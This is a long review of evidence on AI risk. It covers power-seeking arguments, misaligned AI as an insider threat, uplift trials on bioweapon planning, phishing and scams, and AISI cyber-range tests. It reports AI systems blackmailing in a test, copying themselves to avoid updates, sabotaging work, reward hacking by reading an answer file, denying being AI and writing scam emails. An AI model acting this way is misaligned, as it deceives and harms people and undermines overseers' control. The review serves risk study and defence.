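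The example also shows that the argument assumes the agent has a stable goal, drawn at random, and works out the best way to reach it. Developers don't draw goals at random, and no trained system always finds the best option.

Thorstad's main objection is that an agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone who predicts that an AI system will seize resources has to show that none of its other values would stop it. Thorstad thinks language models understand such limits fairly well. He asked GPT-4o whether, if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

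That is weak evidence about what an agent will do. Huang and colleagues describe a test by Anthropic in which its model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail after acknowledging that this was unethical. Thorstad is also arguing against a much larger claim, that AI systems will seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. An agent could be a threat actor with far less power than that. If it copied itself to a rented server to avoid an update, it would be a serious security problem, and it could do this without any interest in disempowering humanity.

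In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much, because it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, but this is little help in judging today's systems.

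Developers could try to train away a system's tendency to seek power by penalising every attempt. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that this might teach the system to seek power discreetly, because doing so often produces useful results, which are rewarded when nobody notices how the system achieved them.

Reward hacking is much the better documented of the two routes to motive. Researchers see it regularly in ordinary tasks, whereas the evidence for instrumental convergence is mostly theory and staged scenarios. Zhang and colleagues did find that threats to a model's operation or goals tended to produce more misbehaviour than other threats, but they caution that they had too few scenarios to rank the threats reliably.

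### The AI agent as an insider

Security managers use the term "insider" for someone who does harm from a position of trust. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that the term also fits AI models in sensitive government work. Under the US government definition they use, an insider has authorised access and uses it, "wittingly or unwittingly", in a way that damages national security. AI models now run on classified military networks, and the Pentagon's platform GenAI.mil has more than 1.3 million users, so models clearly meet the first condition. For the second, they cite laboratory tests in which models leaked information, sabotaged work or tried to copy themselves elsewhere, though they add that a model may behave differently in real use. Most of the existing rules define an insider as a person, so insider-risk programmes may not cover AI at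 all.

In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They say the definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person".

The two definitions set different standards. A clerk who emails a secret file to the wrong address is an insider risk under the American definition, as is an AI agent that makes the same mistake, but neither is a threat actor. RUSI's definition is closer to that of a threat actor, because it treats betrayal as exploiting access, or intending to, for unauthorised purposes. Calling an AI system an insider therefore describes its position in an organisation without establishing whether it acts deliberately.

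The comparison is most useful for choosing defences. RUSI recommends that organisations vet an AI system before trusting it and monitor it continuously afterwards, much as they would with staff. Shah and colleagues likewise treat a model as an untrusted insider and limit what it can access. But an AI agent differs from an employee in ways that affect these defences.

Unlike a human employee, a model may run as thousands of copies at once in the same company. If one copy has a dangerous tendency, the others probably have it too, so replacing the copy that misbehaved with a fresh one achieves nothing. Copying also helps the employer, who can test a model many more times than a job applicant. Zhang and colleagues put each model through 875 trial runs.

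The punishments that deter an employee from stealing, such as losing a salary and career or going to prison, don't apply to a model either. The nearest equivalent is shutdown, but Zhang and colleagues used the prospect of it to provoke misbehaviour.

No one knows what disloyalty looks like in a model. RUSI admits that security staff struggle to find reliable warning signs even in people, and considers the problem harder with AI. Defenders have one advantage for now, which is that most AI systems, unlike people, can't act physically on their own. To cause physical damage, they have to work through something else, such as the control system of a power plant.

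### Whether talk of intent is a mistake

Many people object to describing AI systems with words like "motive" and "betrayal". They say that software has no wishes and that such words lead readers to imagine a mind. The objection has some merit. Thorstad notes that arguments about power-seeking usually assume that AI systems have goals and try to maximise them, which may not be true. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash took the harmful action in 54.6% of runs, but its written reasoning showed all four of the following elements in only 30% of responses: noticing the threat, noticing the opening, recognising that using the opening would be wrong, and justifying what it did. At least one element was therefore missing in some of the harmful runs, although models rarely showed none of them. Huang and colleagues reply that they compare the conditions in which harm occurs and do not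 claim that AI systems are like people inside.

A second objection is that every such event is a failure of engineering or supervision, because someone wrote a bad scoring program, left a password within reach or didn't watch the logs. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, point out that aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices have all behaved in ways that their operators couldn't stop in time, and nobody needed a theory of motive to investigate those accidents. Thaman's results also support the objection, since simple changes to the test environment, such as removing the answer file, cut the rate of exploits by 87.7%, from about 6.5% to 0.8%. However, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, so better engineering removes the openings that engineers have thought of but not the models' tendency to look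 for others.

The label may also shift blame. If a company can announce that its model "went rogue", the public may forget who built it, gave it access and profited from it. This is a good reason to word public statements carefully, but treating a model as a possible adversary doesn't have to excuse anyone. Delaney and colleagues quote the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which makes developers who sign it responsible for protecting against insider threats, including sabotage by models.

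The best reply to all three objections is that an AI agent, unlike a failed hard drive, may look for a way around a control that blocks it, and defenders have to plan for that whether or not the agent "wants" anything. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a safety argument, the RobotCorp case, that takes this approach. The argument starts from the assumption that the AI is misaligned and covers only whether monitoring and other controls would catch what it does.

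This reply justifies planning for an adversary, but it doesn't prove that one exists. The distinction matters after an incident because the remedies differ. If an agent deleted a database because its instructions were ambiguous, the operator should rewrite them, but clearer instructions may not help if the agent was hiding an earlier error. A reasonable rule, for purposes of defence, is to call a system a threat actor when it takes harmful steps that nobody ordered, in pursuit of some goal, and adapts them to get around obstacles. Using this label doesn't shift moral or legal responsibility away from people.

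### A checklist for judging cases

Under this rule, an AI system can be a threat actor to a greater or lesser degree. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues already grade the danger of losing control of AI from 0 to 5, but their scale measures how widespread and severe worrying behaviour has become across all systems. Judging a single case, such as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face, requires different questions.

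| Question | Weak or no case for a threat actor | Partial case | Strong case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | A person asked for the harm | A person set a harmless task | Nobody gave the system the goal it pursued |
| Who chose the harmful step? | A person specified it | A person allowed a broad range of methods that included it | The system chose it, outside anything a person had allowed |
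| Had anyone told the system not to? | No, and the limit was unclear | Only in general terms | Yes, in terms that covered this step |
| Did it persist when blocked? | It stopped or asked for help | It tried the same thing again | It found another way or hid what it was doing |
| Could it survive being switched off? | No | It had left copies or access that its operators could find and remove | It was running somewhere its operators couldn't reach |

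If a person asked for the harm, that person is a threat actor and the case is misuse, whatever the answers to the other questions. The agent may still have gone beyond its instructions, in which case the same questions need to be answered separately for each extra step.

The o3 run in Thaman's test is a weak case for counting an AI system as a threat actor. A person set a harmless task, and o3 chose to take a shortcut by reading the answer file. But the instructions didn't forbid this, and when Thaman removed the file, o3 did the task honestly. The case would be much stronger if an agent with the same task had been clearly told to stay in its own folder, found the answers in a locked folder, and stole a password to open it, even if it did so only to get a good score.

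The fourth question, whether the system adapted to obstacles, deserves the most weight, since adapting distinguishes an adversary from an accident. It is often the hardest to answer, because many agents never meet an obstacle and investigators then have to rerun the task with one in place. The last question concerns loss of control. It is separate from whether the attack was deliberate, but it determines how much danger remains.

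## Experiments with people who use AI or are targeted by it

The claim that AI lets more people do serious harm depends on uplift, which is how much more people can do with AI than without it. Measuring uplift therefore requires a control group of people without AI. Suppose 30 out of 100 volunteers write a workable attack plan with a chatbot's help. If 28 out of 100 similar volunteers manage it with a search engine, the chatbot makes little difference, but if only 5 do, it makes a large one. Researchers assign volunteers to the groups at random because people who choose to use AI may also be more skilled or more patient than those who don't.

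A trial by Amazon shows that results without a control group can be misleading. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with little scientific training to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Some had an unreleased AI model, while the control group had only a search engine. The chemical plans written with the model's help were not better than the control group's by the margin the researchers had set in advance, even though experts rated the model's instructions as at least as good as those of a teacher with a doctorate in 69% of these plans.

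### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do hands-on laboratory work. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Earlier trials of this kind had ten participants or fewer. One of the senior authors was Righetti, whose estimate of the risk of bioterrorism depends on how many people AI could help to make a virus. Righetti explains in a post for METR (2026) that they ran the trial because, by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but it was unclear how much this would help a novice in a real laboratory.

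The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had hardly any laboratory experience. They worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its known genetic sequence, and had to figure out how to do each one themselves. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

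The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

Nine successes are too few to tell whether AI made a difference. If three more people in the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 9.1%, well above the other group's. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Experts and superforecasters also expected too much, predicting 12% and 27%. With so few people finishing, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean about 12% of the AI group finishing instead of 6.6%.

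The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a quarter lower) to 2.62 (more than double). The probability that AI helps at all is about 86% under the model. For the whole sequence of three core tasks, the model's estimate is 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35, so the 1.42 can't be multiplied by itself for each task.

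The researchers did this analysis after the trial to make up for the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than a comparison planned in advance. It is most useful for ruling out very large effects. For example, the models of mid-2025 almost certainly did not give novices a fivefold gain on tasks like these. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a gain of that size with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

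There are clearer signs that AI helped people make partial progress. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at cell culture (keeping living cells growing in the laboratory), compared with 55.3% in the internet group. Among those who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%. That gap would be unlikely to arise by chance if this were the only comparison, but the researchers made many, and one could look significant by luck. The overall pattern is more convincing. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more of the AI group than of the internet group completed the step.

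According to the participants' records, the models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which may have kept more participants from finishing. The AI group sent in their first requests for materials sooner, but because of these errors, their requests were no more often correct. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it. During the trial, the AI users came to think AI was helping them less, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

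One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that was set up by AI companies and might prefer a reassuring result. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the researchers publicly registered their main measure before they started.

### Planning an attack on paper

In the best-known early trials, from 2024, people only had to write plans. The research organisation RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. It found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI gave biologists and students a version of GPT-4 and found small improvements that could have been due to chance. Both trials used older models (RAND's were from summer 2023), so neither result is a guide to current systems.

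By mid-2025, AI could greatly help novices with biology work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts working without it, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

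The models were largely the same ones that Hong and colleagues used, so the larger effect cannot come from better AI and is probably due to the nature of the tasks. The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so a novice could do well by copying the answer. The trial therefore measured how good the models are at such tests as much as what a person can do with them. Ten of the participants alternated between working with and without AI, everyone knew which condition they were in, and a few people found some of the questions online, but these weaknesses in the design are unlikely to account for a fourfold difference.

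In the Amazon trial, each of the 527 participants had to plan a whole attack, from getting the materials to avoiding capture, which is harder than answering questions. Some had the model from the start, while others wrote a plan without it and used it the next day to improve that plan. Experts scored every plan without knowing whether AI had contributed. The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if AI improved both new and existing plans by at least a tenth of the scoring scale and the improvements were unlikely to be due to chance. A real but smaller benefit would not have counted. Only the radiological plans passed this test, and the biological plans improved the least.

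Anthropic's own tests have found larger effects. In one, listed by Gupta and colleagues among earlier trials, people who used Claude Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards partly because of its uplift tests. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier trials of this kind had as few as 8 to 10 participants, so one or two unusually good plans could change the result a lot.

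*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another small trial, this one with newer models. Ten novices used the model Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model, to write plans over five hours. The developers saw no material uplift from Beam, though they mention the small sample and an outlier. No group used only the internet, so the trial can show whether Beam helps novices more than Kimi K3 does, but not how much either model helps.

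### Why paper and laboratory results differ

The two settings differ in the physical work, which a language model can't do, and in the consequences of a mistake. A plan that names the wrong material may lose a mark, or the grader may not notice. In the laboratory, the same mistake can ruin days of work, and the novice then has to realise that something is wrong, describe it to the model, and judge whether the suggested remedy makes sense.

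*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with a basic university education in biology could gain more from AI than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the answers. If so, a trial with novices would underestimate how much AI helps biology graduates, and a written test would overestimate how much it helps people with no laboratory experience.

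The laboratory results only partly fit the objection that information was never the hard part. The researchers expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends heavily on sterile technique and on seeing whether cells look healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it without anyone to teach them, and it was also the task with the best evidence that AI helped. Participants did much worse at molecular cloning, which involves more analysis of genetic sequences, partly because the models got the sequences wrong. Later models may be better at that, so not every failure in the trial is necessarily a lasting limit on what novices can do.

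### Novices and hacking

The difference between planning and doing should be smaller in hacking, because a model can write part of the attack, such as a program that exploits a software flaw, though someone still has to run it. But researchers seem to have run fewer controlled trials of hacking than of biology.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes an experiment in which Meta gave hacking challenges to 62 of its employees. Half were experts in attacking computer systems, and half were technical staff without that expertise. The researchers recorded how far each person got in exploring a network, finding a possible flaw and exploiting it, and how long each step took. Meta reported that its model Llama 3 405B gave neither group a significant advantage over the internet alone. The non-experts were all comfortable with a Linux terminal, so they were more skilled than most of the public.

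That trial tested AI as an adviser, but AI agents have since become able to run hacking tools themselves. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed an undergraduate with no hacking experience who used such an agent on practice challenges and tried to get close to the results of a national competition. A case study of one student can show how a beginner works with an agent and where they get confused, but it can't measure uplift, because nobody knows how the student would have done without the agent.

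Trials with people may also matter less here than in biology. If an agent can carry out an attack after a single instruction, the user's skill has little effect on the outcome, so testing the agent alone is more informative.

### Persuasion by AI and by experts

In the trials so far, the participants played the attacker. Researchers can also study the people an attacker would target, since fraud and propaganda work only if someone believes the message. The natural comparison in such studies is between AI and a human persuader.

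*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them to support the proposal, and then rated it again. They were not told whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

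The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, were paid for their research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some returned for a second round after eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

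| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed and volume. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length at human speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell when their partner was giving them false information, which is worrying because fraudsters are free to lie.

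In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children after a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

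These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a measurable effect on donations. This fading matters a lot for propaganda, which has to keep people convinced until they vote, but much less for fraud, because the victim only has to pay once.

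The results may not fully apply to crime. The participants had agreed to talk to a stranger for a study and spent about 14 minutes doing so, whereas most people ignore unexpected messages. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different from sending someone your savings. Everyone also had to type, which probably put the canvassers at a disadvantage compared with talking in person.

### Phishing emails

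Phishing experiments come closer to a real attack, because researchers send people deceptive emails and count how many click the link. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), a study of 112 people, 30% to 44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with 19% to 28% for generic phishing emails and 69% to 79% for emails that experts wrote using a set of rules for exploiting common biases.

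A year later, AI had caught up with human experts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 54% of recipients clicked on emails that AI had produced without human help, the same share as for the experts' emails. The figure was 56% when a person could correct the AI's work, and 12% for generic phishing. The 101 participants were split into four groups of about 25, so the true rates for AI and the experts could easily differ by 20 percentage points. But AI would be useful for the mass spear phishing that Brundage and colleagues predicted even if it only came close to the experts, as long as it cost much less.

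Older people are a common target of fraud. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two organisations for older people in California. Each person received one to three emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked a link. One email offered free coffee at a charity event. Meta's AI wrote it without objecting, even though the researchers had stated in their request that the aim was to scam people out of money.

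Heiding and Lermen sent no human-written emails for comparison, so the 11% does not measure uplift. It also can't be compared with the 54% from the earlier experiment, which used different participants and emails. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual. But many people who click a link will not go on to enter a password or send money, as most frauds require. The emails by Meta's AI got the most clicks, 8 out of 91, while those by DeepSeek and GPT got none out of 73, but these numbers are too small to rank the models.

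### Scams that build trust over days

In a romance-baiting scam, the fraudster befriends someone online, often with a hint of romance, gains their trust over weeks or months, and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether AI could build the trust, which takes up most of the labour in such scams.

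For seven days, 22 participants each exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, believing that both were people. One was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It split its messages into short bursts, added small typing errors, waited before replying and restarted the conversation if it lapsed. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training in scammers' methods. On the last day, both partners asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also reported trusting the AI more and sent it most of their messages.

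This agent did better than people even without the advantage of long, instant replies that Hackenburg and colleagues found. One reason may be that it was more attentive, as one participant called it "a very good listener". Another possible reason is that its human rivals were less skilled than champion debaters. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers might be more persuasive than university staff, because they have months of practice and many work under threat from the gangs that hold them.

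With only 22 participants, the exact percentages mean little. The AI partner also recommended a productivity app while the human partner recommended a puzzle game, and some people may have preferred one app to the other. The experiment does show that an AI system could keep up a false identity for a week with people who had no reason to suspect it. It did not test whether the system could get them to hand over money, a stage that gangs usually leave to their most experienced staff.

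### What the trials leave out

Hardly any study volunteers are as determined as a serious attacker. Hong and colleagues' participants were paid by the hour, worked four hours a day over 39 sessions (156 hours in total) and were not allowed to study the tasks at home. Righetti expects few people who start work on a biological weapon to carry on for a year, but these few are the ones most likely to succeed. More time would probably help participants both with and without AI, and it is unclear whether the gap between them would grow. People without AI might catch up by reading and practising, or AI might keep some people going who would otherwise give up.

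The laboratory was also fully equipped when the participants arrived. They had to choose the right materials from a list, but they didn't have to buy anything, hide what they were doing or join the separate tasks into one project. An attacker would have to do all three, and the trial didn't measure how much AI would help with them.

Most of the trials tested people working alone. Real plots often involve several people with different skills, and a group with one trained biologist might use AI very differently from a lone student. RAND's trial tested teams, but it used models from 2023.

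Large trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. They warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do. Newer models, or the same models connected to specialised biology tools, might make fewer of the mistakes that held the participants back. The scam experiment is also out of date, because more capable models had already replaced the two that its agent used. Hackenburg and colleagues tested more recent models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, partly because a 14-minute conversation takes much less time to study than eight weeks in a laboratory.

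The trials also differed in their safeguards, which affects what their results mean. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous conversations. A novice using the public versions would probably have received less help, so the trial's modest results are more reassuring than they would be with the filters on. Zhang and colleagues left the models' safeguards in place, but 89.6% of their participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. In the scam experiment, a single line of instruction made the models deny being AI.

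A trial without safeguards better shows what people could do by using an equally capable open-weight model or bypassing a developer's filters. A trial with safeguards shows what an ordinary user can get, but only until the developer changes those safeguards. Gupta and colleagues came closest to measuring how much safeguards can achieve. After the first round of tests, Amazon retrained its model and updated its filters to address the radiological threat. When the researchers repeated the tests, the uplift was below their threshold.

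## Tests of what AI systems can do

Researchers also test AI systems without a human user. They set a task in a sandbox, give the system tools and a limited amount of computing power, and check the result themselves rather than rely on the system's own report. They repeat the test several times because a model may fail at a task it completed an hour earlier.

Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 3 attempts out of 10. It can do at least that well against that network, and a larger budget or better tools might raise the figure. If the test left out the security staff a real company would have, 3 in 10 is probably the most the same model could achieve, with the same budget, against a company that has them. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill or the testers may have set it up badly.

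Capability tests don't measure the rate of harm, whether their results are treated as a floor or a ceiling. The number of real break-ins also depends on how many people want to attack, which targets they choose and whether safeguards stop them, none of which these tests measure.

### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking abilities of AI since 2023. It began by questioning models in a chat, then moved on to single puzzles in which a model must find a weakness in one system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Real attacks link dozens of steps across many machines, so the institute built simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network of about 20 machines in four sections, and the model must steal data from a protected internal database.

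According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps in nine groups. The agent has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal login details, move from machine to machine and take a program apart to learn how it works. It starts with access to the network and a computer full of hacking tools. It runs a command, reads the output and decides what to do next, until it reaches the database or hits its limit of 100 million tokens (pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word). AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

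AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three full runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged just under 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

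By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts. When an attack has many steps, a small gain in reliability at each step can produce a jump like this. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the run, an agent would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish 3 runs in 10, and 98.4% to finish 6 in 10. Real agents can try again, and some steps are much harder than others, but errors build up in the same way.

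Ten attempts is also a very small sample. A model that would finish 45% of the time in the long run has about a one in four chance of finishing three or fewer out of ten, and about the same chance of finishing six or more. Part of the evidence that the newer version was better comes from a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an attack on industrial equipment. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version never did.

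Models also get further with more computing. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and found that each tenfold increase in the computing budget let models complete roughly the same number of additional steps. The researchers saw no point at which the gains stopped, so an attacker with more money than the institute could expect to get further.

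The Last Ones is nevertheless an easier target than a well-defended company. It has no security staff or defensive software, and the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Its designers also made sure there was a route to the database. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it had already been given access.

### A network with defences

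The institute then built harder ranges, and in December 2026 it published results for the hardest, Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its office, administration and research systems are separate, its administrators work from a dedicated machine, and software on its computers looks for attacks. The goal was to recover a reusable form of the password for the research network's main administrator account, and nobody planted a route to it. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route.

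Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on the range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it finished, and a technical fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the unfamiliar systems, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

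The test was easier than its designers intended. A wrongly configured router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could skip the outer machines they were supposed to break into first. The testers had also switched off a Windows feature that protects login details because it did not work well in the simulation. The software also lacked the latest security fixes.

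No one was monitoring the network, so the results don't show whether the models could avoid a competent security team. Another evaluator, Irregular, provides some evidence on this. Its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but scored 52% for evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Astra seems to be much better than Sol at breaking in, but no better at staying hidden. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This need not contradict the Zero Energy results, since "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the router fault weakened the institute's network.

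The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI's description of its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That description holds for this network, since a human helper or a larger budget could only have improved the results, but it does not hold for a company with alert staff. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the institute as saying that a real attacker would still have to get past the developer's safeguards and monitoring, gain a first foothold, and avoid or outpace the defenders.

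But many companies have no staff watching for attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it is possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without human help. He also warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

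### How quickly the tasks get longer

A range gives a result for one network. To measure a trend, AISI uses a larger set of short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as attacking a website. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes with a given reliability, here 80%. Task length is the time a human expert would need, so the model itself may take more or less time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

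The researchers first gave every task a human time. They timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. They then ran each model with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, worked out its time horizon from its successes and failures, and fitted an exponential curve to the best models of each period:

*time horizon after m months = time horizon at the start × 2^(m ÷ doubling time)*

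In November 2025, the institute estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which raises the growth over a year from 2.8-fold to almost sixfold. Leaving out any single model keeps the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The institute also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's tests of software engineering, a related skill.

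Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would take about 23 months to grow to eight hours. But Mythos Preview, announced about six months after Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, completed all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its time.

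Those six tasks are also the main weakness of the estimate. Few experts have tried them, and the longest takes only 12 hours, so the set can't show how long a task must be before the newest models become unreliable. Without the token limit, models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. The institute doesn't know whether the two models' results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The Astra results on Zero Energy suggest that rapid progress continued after the spring, but success on one network can't be converted into a doubling time.

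### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

AI companies use capability tests to decide how strongly to guard a model. They publish thresholds, each describing an ability that would call for stronger safeguards, and then judge whether a new model has reached any of them.

OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking is "Critical". With the right tools and access, a model at this level can discover unknown software flaws (zero-days) and develop attacks that exploit them. Installing every available fix protects a company only partly against such a model, because zero-days have no fix yet. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI (2026) said that the model had reached it, the first of the company's models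 to do so.

OpenAI released Astra even though it reached "Critical", and describes it as the most capable model it has ever broadly deployed. The public version has safeguards against cyberattacks that AISI's test version lacked. The "Critical" label describes what the model could do without those safeguards, so the danger to outsiders depends on how well the safeguards work.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. It judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached only the first. A model that helps people make a known weapon mainly increases the number of people who could attack. One that helps design a new weapon could also make each attack more harmful, because existing vaccines, treatments and detectors might not work against the weapon.

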